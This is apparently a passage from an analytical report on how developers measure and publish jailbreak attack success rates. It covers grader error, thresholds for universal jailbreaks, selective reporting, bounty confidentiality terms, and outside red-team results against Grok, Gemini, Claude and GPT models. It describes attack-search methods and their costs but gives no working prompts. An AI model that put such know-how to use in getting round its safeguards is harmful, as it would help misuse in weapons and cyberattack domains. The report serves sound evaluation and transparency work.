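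A developer therefore has a good reason to double-check attacks that appear to have succeeded. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a test of two Anthropic models, double-checked all of them. But such checks can only lower the ASR. Someone also has to check a sample of the answers that the grader marked as harmless, to find harmful ones it missed.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six automatic graders with human judgments on two datasets. JailbreakQR contains 400 responses from four models, and three people labelled each response. JailMeter-Eva contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, excluding outright refusals, and human labellers marked 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. Five of the graders need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five to compare the grading methods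 themselves.

The best-performing grader, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each one. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva, and wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successful. Each dataset came from work that also introduced one of the graders, which might favour that grader, but JADES came first on both.

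JailbreakBench, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of JailMeter-Eva, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 real jailbreaks. Its ASR would be about 26%, close to the true 22%, because many of the false positives and misses cancelled out. A grader can therefore get the total roughly right while misjudging many individual answers, and its mistakes might not cancel out on another model's answers.

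*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found larger errors on 596 human-labelled responses. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, although 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%, so a developer that used the worst of them could miss 94% of its model's harmful answers.

Bin Safi also tested how much the ASR changes when only the grader changes. Eight graders sorted the same 900 responses into refusals, evasive answers, harmful help and gibberish. The share they counted as harmful help ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On 900 responses from another model, the share ranged from zero to 19.9%. The small grader that counted none as harmful help still produced labels that matched those of Bin Safi's reference grader on 78.0% of these responses, because most were clear refusals.

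Three small graders caused most of the spread by labelling harmful answers as evasive. Without them, the highest figure was only 1.7 to 2.8 times the lowest, depending on the set of responses. Small graders are popular because they are cheap to run and their behaviour doesn't change when a supplier updates its model. A developer could choose one for those reasons and unknowingly report an ASR far below what a better grader would find. The errors might be smaller at a large developer, because a larger grader tuned for safety did not have this problem and Bin Safi tested only small open models as targets.

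The definition of success can matter even more than the grader's accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tried one kind of attack on 50 requests with each of three models. Its ASR was 96.0% if they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase, but 2.7% if the answer also had to be specific and convincing. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers merely restated the request. Requiring useful help therefore makes sense, though a developer might demand too much. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, partly because the outputs that did come from the model contained only general, already public information. Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders can't check without seeing the outputs.

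### What counts as a universal jailbreak

A developer that reports finding no universal jailbreak needs to explain what would have counted as one. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, which means at least 16 in a test with 20 requests. OpenAI's first filter required success only on "multiple examples", so a jailbreak that worked on 12 of the 20 would pass it and then be tried on longer tasks.

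If a jailbreak must work on a larger share of requests to count as universal, a developer will report fewer universal jailbreaks from the same findings. Developers can defend a strict threshold, because jailbreaks that work on almost every request save an attacker the most effort. But a jailbreak that works on 60% of requests could still be very dangerous. If developers published the share of requests on which the best jailbreak worked, readers could apply their own threshold.

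### Comparison with the previous model

Comparing a new model only with its predecessor can make its ASR look better without changing it. If the ASR falls from 40% to 20%, the developer can say it has halved, but one harmful request in five still succeeds. FAR.AI complains that developers usually make this kind of comparison, which shows whether a model has improved but not whether it is secure. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol's jailbreak resistance as comparable to its recent predecessors'. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 performs much like the company's earlier models on requests covered by its usage policy.

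Developers have a good practical reason for this, because they can run the same test, with the same grader, on all their own models, whereas competitors' published figures come from different tests. Developers can also test each other's public models. xAI ran its hacking test on models from OpenAI and Anthropic with their standard safeguards on, although xAI had designed the test.

### Patching and retesting

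Suppose testers try 50 attacks and 10 of them work, an ASR of 20%. The developer blocks those 10 and repeats the test, and the ASR falls to 0%. If the fix blocks only those 10 attacks, 50 new attacks of the same kind would still succeed about 20% of the time. If the fix corrects an underlying weakness, the new attacks might nearly all fail. The retest gives 0% in both cases, so it can't show which kind of fix the developer made.

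A machine learning model can score perfectly on the data it was trained on and do badly on new data, so researchers measure performance on examples they kept out of training. The same caution applies to GPT-5.6's fall from 10% to 0% on one attack. Developers need to retest an attack after patching it, because the patch might not work at all, but a 0% result doesn't show that the model resists similar attacks. According to OpenAI, the AI Security Institute expected further testing to find jailbreaks similar to those the company had already worked to fix.

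A developer can better estimate the attack success rate by randomly setting aside some attacks before patching and testing the final safeguards only on those. OpenAI does something like this for biology refusals, where its test includes artificial prompts that it kept out of training. This method still covers only attacks like the ones the developer has already collected.

Even with entirely new attacks, a small test can't establish that the attack success rate is zero. If the true rate were 6%, 50 independent attacks would all fail about 5% of the time (0.94^50), so a developer that sees no successes in 50 attacks can't confidently rule out a rate of several percent.

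### What readers need to know about an ASR

Bin Safi proposes a minimum of eight items that testers should publish with any jailbreak rate, mostly about the grader. Nguyen and colleagues also want testers to record the attackers' resources, and Chouldechova and colleagues ask for the grader's error rates on each model. To interpret a developer's ASR, a reader needs to know at least:

- where the attacks came from, whether they could adapt, and how much time and computing power went into them;
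- how many attempts the attackers made per request, and whether the ASR counts attempts or requests;
- how many harmful requests there were, where they came from, and the result for each category;
- the exact version of the model and the layers switched on;
- who or what graded the answers, the instructions and definition of success, and how often the grader disagreed with people on answers from the same model;
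- the threshold for any claim about universal jailbreaks;
- whether the developer had already trained or patched the safeguards against the same attacks;
- how often the same configuration refused harmless requests.

A developer can disclose nearly all of this without publishing a working attack.

xAI's jailbreak result for Grok 4.5 shows how much these details matter. The company reported that the model complied with only 0.73% of the prompts it should have refused when under attack. It described the attacks as a broad and continuously updated set, with both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, but did not give the number of prompts or the number of attempts at each one. If xAI made one attempt per prompt, and every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed on about 52% of prompts. If it had already made 100 attempts per prompt and counted any success,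 0.73% would be an excellent result.

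## Which results are published and which are left out

Selective reporting means publishing some tests or measures and omitting others because of what they showed. A developer that does this can mislead readers even if it describes every published test fully and reports every number correctly, because readers don't know about the omitted results. The problem is familiar from drug trials, where companies have left unfavourable results unpublished.

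### How selection lowers a correct figure

Take a model whose true ASR is 10%, and a test that uses 200 newly drawn harmful requests each time. Chance alone will make the results vary. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between one test's result and the true rate, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

A developer that runs the test once will get 10% on average. If it runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest result, that result will average about 7.5%, which is 1.16 standard errors below the true value. The lowest of ten averages about 6.7%, or 1.54 standard errors below. Larger tests reduce the effect. With 2,000 requests per test, the lowest of ten would average about 9.0%. A developer can remove the effect by publishing the average of all its runs.

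Choosing between different sets of attacks can make a much bigger difference. If a developer tries five sets with true ASRs of 2%, 6%, 10%, 25% and 57%, the average is 20%, but a developer that publishes only the first result reports 2%. Larger tests don't correct this gap, because they only measure the 2% more precisely.

Measured compliance with harmful requests can vary widely with the choice of attacks. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with 0.04% of harmful requests under the company's standard set of jailbreaks, 1.0% under longer attacks and 3.9% on a public benchmark called StrongREJECT. The highest figure is almost 100 times the lowest. xAI published all three, so readers can see the difference.

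Developers can publish results selectively without planning to hide anything. Staff will probably check a surprising 57% for mistakes more carefully than a pleasing 2%, and they may well find a real fault in the test and drop it. They might also have dropped the test that produced the 2% if they had checked it as carefully.

### Why silence doesn't reveal a bad result

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose five developers run the same safeguard test and get attack success rates of 2%, 6%, 10%, 25% and 57%. They can withhold their results but can't lie about them. If all five withhold, customers assume the average, 20%, so the three developers with lower rates gain by publishing. Customers then know that the remaining two average 41%, so the developer with 25% publishes as well. That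 leaves only the developer with 57%, and customers can work out its result without seeing it.

The argument assumes that customers know every developer ran the test. Suppose instead that only half of developers run it, and that any developer's true ASR is equally likely to be one of the same five figures. A developer that got 57% can now keep quiet and pass for one that never ran the test. Customers will assume that a silent developer has an ASR of about 26%:

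(0.5 × 20% + 0.1 × 57%) / 0.6 ≈ 26%.

Here 0.5 is the share of developers that ran no test, and 0.1 is the share that ran it and got 57%. If only one developer in ten ran the test, those that got 25% would also benefit from withholding their results, because customers would assume about 21% for any developer that published nothing. Developers can hide more bad results when customers know less about who ran the test.

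Safeguard testing fits the theory even less well, because a developer that omits a test usually still publishes a long system card full of other results. A reader who sees an attack success rate of 2% can't tell whether the developer ran one test or five. Even a reader who knows that a result was left out can't assume the test went badly, because developers also have security reasons for withholding some results.

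### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders can rarely count the tests that a developer didn't publish. They could do so, at least roughly, for Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and developers can also enter unreleased models under false names. The rankings measure how much people like a model's answers, not how well the model resists misuse, but developers have a similar opportunity to choose which results to publish.

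*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models. Developers did not have to publish every variant's score, so they could try many and publish only the best. Willison noted that the Llama 4 model at the top of the ranking wasn't the one Meta released to the public. The paper proposed that the website publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three.

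LMArena's operators disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores in a simulation where private testing raised a model's score by more than 100 points. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such scores, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests, while one 11 points ahead should win less than 52%.

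LMArena also replied that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the website had room for. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena's argument about the size of the effect has some merit. If the variants are nearly identical, the best one leads mostly by luck, and luck has little effect on scores after thousands of votes. A variant that really is better deserves its higher score, provided that the developer then releases it. But LMArena's estimate doesn't address the complaint that readers never saw the other scores.

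LMArena's best defence is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so any lucky advantage soon disappears. That defence doesn't apply to a system card, where an attack success rate normally stays as first published. A developer should try several versions of its safeguards and release the strongest, but it should then test that version again with new attacks, because its score in the first comparison was probably helped a little by luck.

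### Results with and without safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards shows what an attacker could get from it by defeating them all, while testing it with safeguards shows how often they fail. A developer that publishes only one of these results leaves out information readers need to judge the risk.

FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) compared what developers had published about seven AI systems. OpenAI published results both with and without safeguards for its o1 model, but had not yet done so for the newer model behind its Deep Research tool. Anthropic published results only for versions of Claude that rarely refused, which it did not clearly define, and none with safeguards on. Google published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Meta offered one vague sentence about its weapons tests of Llama 3.1, Alibaba gave only basic results with safeguards on, and DeepSeek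 published no safety evaluation of R1.

FAR.AI also ran a small demonstration with questions about hazardous chemistry. It had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so it measured knowledge with factual questions too mild to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of these correctly. When FAR.AI turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%, a difference in risk that readers could not have seen from the knowledge scores alone. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only about 45% of the factual questions correctly, so a report of refusals alone would have left out how much less it knew than o1.

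According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, developers used to argue that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accept that their most powerful models might have them and base their safety claims on safeguards such as classifiers. The failure rate of these safeguards hardly matters when a model can't help anyone build a weapon, but it becomes one of the most important numbers in its model card once the model might be able to.

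Reporting has also improved at at least some companies. OpenAI published CyberGym results for GPT-5.6 under attack with blocking off and on, using the same tasks both times, so readers can see how much the blocking achieved. xAI's figures are harder to compare because they come from different tests. Without safeguards, Grok 4.6 reproduced 79.7% of the software vulnerabilities in CyberGym. With safeguards, it complied with 6.9% of the harmful or borderline requests in the company's own hacking test. The difference between these figures doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards, because the second test might have produced a much lower figure than CyberGym even without them.

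Comparisons between companies can mislead in the same way. In the first version of its card for Grok 4.5, dated 14 July 2026, xAI reported CyberGym scores of 80.4% for Grok and 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. xAI explained in a footnote that Opus had refused every task. The chart therefore compared Grok's ability without safeguards with Opus's refusals. In a revision dated 20 July, xAI replaced the zero with 78.1%, a figure from Anthropic's system card, which reduced the apparent gap from 80 points to about two.

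### Measures that xAI stopped publishing

Omissions are easier to notice when a developer publishes a measure and later drops it. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) both describe filters that xAI uses to block requests about biological and chemical weapons before they reach the model, but neither gives the share of harmful requests that the filters missed.

In November 2025 xAI introduced a new filter with Grok 4.1 and published its miss rates. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and 0% of those for chemistry. When the requests included an attack meant to defeat the filter, it missed 20% of those for biology and 12% of those for chemistry. These figures are not attack success rates for the whole system, because the model may still refuse a request that passes the filter.

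The next card in the series, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), no longer reports the miss rates, although xAI still wrote that the filter refused almost all direct requests. The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 also omit them. By then xAI had also stopped publishing results from two public benchmarks, AgentHarm and AgentDojo. AgentHarm measures how often a model carries out malicious tasks that take several steps, and AgentDojo measures how often an attacker can hijack a model that is working on something else.

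| Model and date of card | Biology filter, missed under attack | Chemistry filter, missed under attack | AgentHarm, harmful tasks not refused | AgentDojo, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | not given | not given | 14% | 2% |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | not given | not given | 8% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking, November 2025 | 20% | 12% | 14% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | not given | not given | 30% | 33% |
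| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | not given | not given | not given | not given |

The table leaves out some releases. Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* refers to a separate xAI card for that model, and Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists a newer Grok 4.7.

In this series, xAI published the filter's miss rates only once, and it stopped publishing AgentHarm and AgentDojo results right after reporting its worst scores on them. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but there are also several innocent explanations, and xAI gives no reason for the changes in the later cards.

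One possible explanation is a change of policy. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December 2025, between the model cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and a company with a new framework might reasonably want new measures. That could explain why xAI stopped publishing the filter figures, but it is a weaker explanation for dropping the two benchmarks, since both were still in the Grok 4.20 card.

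Another possible explanation is that xAI redesigned its cards with Grok 4.5, the first of a new family of models, developed with the coding company Cursor. The new jailbreak test, which produced the 0.73% figure, includes attacks spread over several messages, while the old one used only single messages. xAI also began to report how often the model refused dangerous biology requests with every safeguard on, which was 97.9% for Grok 4.5. For most readers, this is more useful than a figure for the filter alone, but it doesn't replace the missing rates because xAI doesn't describe those requests as attacks on the safeguards.

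xAI has also published plenty of results that it could have left out. The 30% and 33% for Grok 4.20 are themselves examples. Grok 4.6 did worse than Grok 4.5 on StrongREJECT, with compliance rising from 1.5% to 3.9%, and slightly worse on requests about self-harm. In the Grok 4.1 card, the company disclosed that a mistake had affected its earlier refusal results. It had described a test in six languages but had scored only the English prompts. The earlier cards gave a compliance rate of 0% for harmful requests without a jailbreak. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of them, depending on the version. xAI warned that the old and new figures were not directly comparable. A company that hid every bad result would hardly have volunteered this one.

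The cards alone don't show why xAI dropped these measures, but readers can no longer track three known weaknesses. For example, the later cards in the table don't show whether the 20% miss rate has improved since November 2025.

A developer can avoid such doubts by explaining why it dropped a measure, or by publishing the old and new measures side by side for one model. xAI did something similar in August 2026, when it added StrongREJECT and gave results for both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. Grok 4.5's July card had reported a single jailbreak figure of 0.73%. On StrongREJECT, which uses a different set of attacks, the model's ASR was 1.5%. xAI may not have run StrongREJECT on Grok 4.5 until after the July card.

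### Confidentiality terms in bounty programmes

Developers can also prevent outsiders from publishing what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that involve biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the terms quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without its express consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications.

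Under these terms, only the developer knows how many jailbreaks people reported, how serious they were and how long the fixes took, unless it publishes that information. A participant who believes the developer wrongly rejected a universal jailbreak can't show the evidence to anyone else. Anthropic, for example, says that a bounty produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours. That may be accurate, but if similar terms applied, the participants, who are best placed to dispute the claim, had agreed not to share their evidence.

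There is a good security reason for secrecy. If a researcher published a working jailbreak for biological weapons, anybody could use it until the developer fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this argument, but think the agreements require much more secrecy than it justifies and do more to protect companies' reputations than the public.

Some secrecy could still be justified after a fix. An attacker might get around the patch by changing the jailbreak slightly, or use the original on another company's model. But the risk to other companies also counts against the current terms, because the terms don't clearly allow a participant to warn those companies.

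The security argument is weakest for summary figures. A developer could publish how many jailbreaks were reported, how many it accepted and the average time to a fix without helping an attacker much. For individual findings, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed delay. They also want exceptions for reports to governments and to other affected developers. Researchers who find faults in ordinary software have traditionally waited a few months before publishing, which gives the company time to fix them.

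Strict terms may also put off some of the best attackers. When OpenAI ran a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained about the agreement, and one who worked on similar questions thought it was "a lot to ask". A few comments don't show how many skilled people stayed away, but if many did, the bounty would produce fewer jailbreaks even if the safeguards were no stronger.

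Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security faults. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by people from several disciplines, and relies on the feedback buttons in its products for reports of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method. A researcher who hasn't signed an agreement is freer to publish, but has no safe way to report a very dangerous jailbreak before publishing.

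Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable doesn't pay researchers, but it requires no non-disclosure agreement and explicitly lets them report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

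## Developers' figures compared with outside tests

Outside testers have attacked several of the models that developers describe in their system cards. Their results can seem to contradict the developers' figures even when both are correct, because the two sides rarely measure the same thing. xAI's Grok 4.5 is the clearest example. In its card of 14 July 2026, xAI reported that under attacks the company had chosen itself, the model complied with 0.73% of the prompts it should have refused. In the week of 13 July, FAR.AI attacked the same model through xAI's public API. It tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and found 63 universal jailbreaks, at an average cost of about $58 per jailbreak.

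### How FAR.AI tested the models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 attack techniques, most adapted from public sources. These techniques can be combined into more than 100 million complete attacks. The team's software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer picked another 500. The team fixed all the attacks in advance. It left out adaptive attacks, which can work better against strong safeguards, because running them at this scale would have cost too much.

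The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests with little legitimate use, and two outside experts rated each of these. The other half were less technical but openly harmful.

To save money, the team tested each attack in up to three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team tested attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of them (75%). Reaching this threshold in one domain was enough. The first round probably discarded few good attacks, since an attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing it.

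| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated at over $14,000 |

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in any of the four models. The expert-guided attacks found ten such jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5, so xAI seems to have improved its protection against biological misuse. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

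### Why both Grok figures can be true

xAI's 0.73% is an average over many prompts and attacks, while FAR.AI counted the attacks that passed a threshold. Suppose that 63 of 1,000 attacks work on exactly 75% of requests in one of five equally weighted domains, and that nothing else ever works. The average ASR over all attacks and requests is then

63/1,000 × 0.75 × 1/5 ≈ 0.95%.

This is close to xAI's figure. By the same arithmetic, an average of 0.73% allows for up to 48 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 attacks. FAR.AI's actual average must have been higher than 0.95%, because some jailbreaks worked in more than one domain. xAI's prompts may also have covered milder kinds of harm. The calculation therefore shows only that the two figures are compatible, not that the sets of attacks were similar.

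An attacker can keep using whatever works, so the best attack matters more to them than the average. Of FAR.AI's 1,000 attacks on Grok 4.5, 937 fell short, but someone who tried them all could reuse one of the other 63. OpenAI's practice of reporting the success rate of the best jailbreak it found is therefore more informative about this risk than xAI's average.

The expert-guided attacks are harder to reconcile with xAI's statement that Grok 4.5 "stays robust" under "intense adversarial pressure". If 385 of 500 attacks worked on 75% of requests in one domain and every other attempt failed, the average ASR would be about 11.6%, almost 16 times xAI's 0.73%. xAI's figure may well be correct for its own attacks, but FAR.AI's results are good evidence that its wording was too strong, at least outside biology.

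The gap largely disappears when the model is tested without jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times this way, and counted it as a failure if any of the ten answers gave useful harmful help. Grok 4.5 failed on 7 of 72 radiological and nuclear requests (9.7%), 1 of 72 biological requests (1.4%) and none of the 72 chemical requests. xAI reported that the model failed to refuse 2.1%, 2.1% and 3.3% of its own dangerous requests in the same three areas. FAR.AI's 9.7% is higher than xAI's 2.1%, but would correspond to only about 1% per attempt if the attempts were independent. For chemistry, FAR.AI found a lower failure rate than xAI did. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different requests and FAR.AI applied a stricter definition of harmful help.

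### xAI's revision of the card

xAI published a revised card on 20 July, nine days before FAR.AI announced its results. The 0.73% figure stayed the same. xAI now wrote that the model was "incorrectly complying" with those prompts, but still did not give the number of prompts or attempts.

Some of the other changes affect how readers interpret the safeguard results. In the first version, xAI wrote that it had run two tests of hazardous biological and chemical knowledge with its release safeguards on. In the revision, it wrote that it ran the tests in that chapter without any safeguards unless otherwise stated. The scores were 90.9% and 87.3% in both versions. A reader of the first version might have concluded that the safeguards let the model answer most of these questions, but under the revised description, the scores measure only the model's knowledge.

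The revision also seems to contain a new mistake. On DeepSearchQA, a web research test, Grok 4.5's score fell from 85.3% to 38.4% and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 84.8% to 40.7%. The new figures exactly match the models' scores on RelBench, an unrelated database test, so somebody probably copied them into the wrong place. The mistake made Grok look worse, which suggests carelessness rather than an attempt to flatter the model. When an outsider finds an error in a card, carelessness is worth considering before a conflict of interest.

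### How far to trust FAR.AI's figures

FAR.AI's grader used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to check whether an answer complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the answer passed all three checks. To validate the grader, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The grader agreed with them on 89.0% of the answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

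This validation has two weaknesses. The sample included no answers from Grok 4.5, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the error rates on those models could be different. The labellers also rechecked only the 84 answers on which they and the grader had disagreed. That review raised agreement from 86.0% to 89.0% and could not have lowered it.

FAR.AI probably undercounted the universal jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini, because the grader missed successes far more often than it counted failures as successes. With these error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average (0.764 × 90% + 0.023 × 10%), below the 75% threshold.

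The problem was worst in biology, where the grader missed 20 of 60 successful answers. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the threshold, so some biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini could have gone uncounted. The miss rate must have varied between attacks, though, because ten attacks on Grok 4.3 reached the threshold in biology. Grader errors are less likely to explain the zeros for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. After the second look, the labellers had found no successful attack in 100 random answers from Opus 4.7 or 100 from GPT-5.5.

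Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks doesn't rule them out. If 0.3% of the 100 million possible combinations, or 300,000, were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000). Timm and colleagues themselves describe the test as a minimum standard that does not guarantee security.

The cost estimates need the most caution. The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is FAR.AI's spending on random attacks, about $3,650, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. It leaves out the cost of building the toolkit, and a real attacker would not already have that toolkit. A second estimate in the same work covers an attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak, and it discounts nearly identical jailbreaks. Excluding biology, this estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. For Fable 5 and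 GPT-5.6 Sol, it is more than $14,200 in every domain.

FAR.AI's headline claim was that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold, but this compares the $58 from the first method with the $14,000 from the second. Under the second method alone, the two strongest models cost at least 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5 for chemical weapons and at least 69 times as much for cyberattacks. The ranking of the four models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried, so it deserves more trust than the dollar figures.

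FAR.AI tested only harmful requests, so its results don't show how often each model refuses harmless ones. Fable 5's interface blocked all 360 requests before the model could answer, even without a jailbreak. Strong safeguards would do this, but so would safeguards that also block many harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an outside index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

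### Google DeepMind's reply

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied that people should not treat FAR.AI's results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that Google tests its models extensively for severe misuse and protects them with several layers of safeguards.

Shah is right that FAR.AI counts jailbreaks without weighing their severity. A universal jailbreak for explosives counts as much as one for biological weapons. Random search found no universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Gemini. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would have helped an attacker. Gemini also had the highest rate of wrongly flagged answers of the four models in the validation sample, at 4.6%.

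These objections don't account for the result, however. A false positive rate of 4.6% is far too low to lift many failed attacks above a 75% threshold, and 231 of the 500 expert-guided attacks reached it. As far as the press reported, Shah also gave no evidence that these particular jailbreaks were mild. An agreed severity scale would make such disputes easier to settle. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes one proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google co-founded.

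### Three results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 took the equivalent of about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI then cut the success rate of the most effective one from 10.0% to 0%.

The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its cyber testing. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute often needed only hours to develop them. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they did not seem to make the model less capable.

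FAR.AI then tried 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. All three results can be correct, because the attackers had different skills and access. The institute's experts could adapt their attacks. They could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and see about as much of its monitoring system as the company's private red-teamers could. A criminal would not have this access and would probably need longer. FAR.AI had only ordinary access, and its attacks could not adapt.

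OpenAI's programs had enormous resources, yet a few people at the institute with good access kept finding jailbreaks within hours. This suggests that a large computing budget is a poor guide to how thoroughly someone has tested a safeguard. OpenAI did not give a CyberGym success rate for the institute's jailbreaks, so readers can't compare them directly with the 10.0%.

The card's introduction also gives customers a more favorable picture than the whole card does. OpenAI opened with the six most important things to know, including the 700,000 GPU-hours, while the institute's universal jailbreaks appear only on page 77 of 80. OpenAI did not hide the result, and it acknowledged elsewhere in the card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

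### The unverified fix for GPT-5.5

The institute had also tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says that the institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration fault. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, based on the institute's own report, gives the same account, so OpenAI does not seem to have softened these findings.

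OpenAI also wrote that the launch version of GPT-5.5 blocked all the verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns. This claim covers only attacks those campaigns had already found, and it doesn't make up for the institute's failed check. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 about two months later, but it used fixed attacks, and OpenAI could have changed the safeguards in the meantime.

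Testers jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours and GPT-5.6 "within hours", but these times don't show whether OpenAI's safeguards improved between April and July. OpenAI said that it gave testers unprecedented access for GPT-5.6, and better access makes jailbreaks easier to find. Neither card gives enough detail to separate the strength of the safeguards from the help the testers received.

OpenAI's own figures for a single model can also change. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 avoided prohibited answers to 97.9% of difficult prompts about violent crime. In July, it reported 94.0% for the same category, which means the failure rate nearly tripled, from 2.1% to 6.0%. OpenAI explained that its comparison figures come from recent versions of older models and may differ from those it published at launch. If an outside tester had reported the July figure, people might have accused OpenAI of overstating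 the model's safety in April.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Each company used its own tests, and both switched off some of their outer safeguards for the testing. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, although o3 did well.

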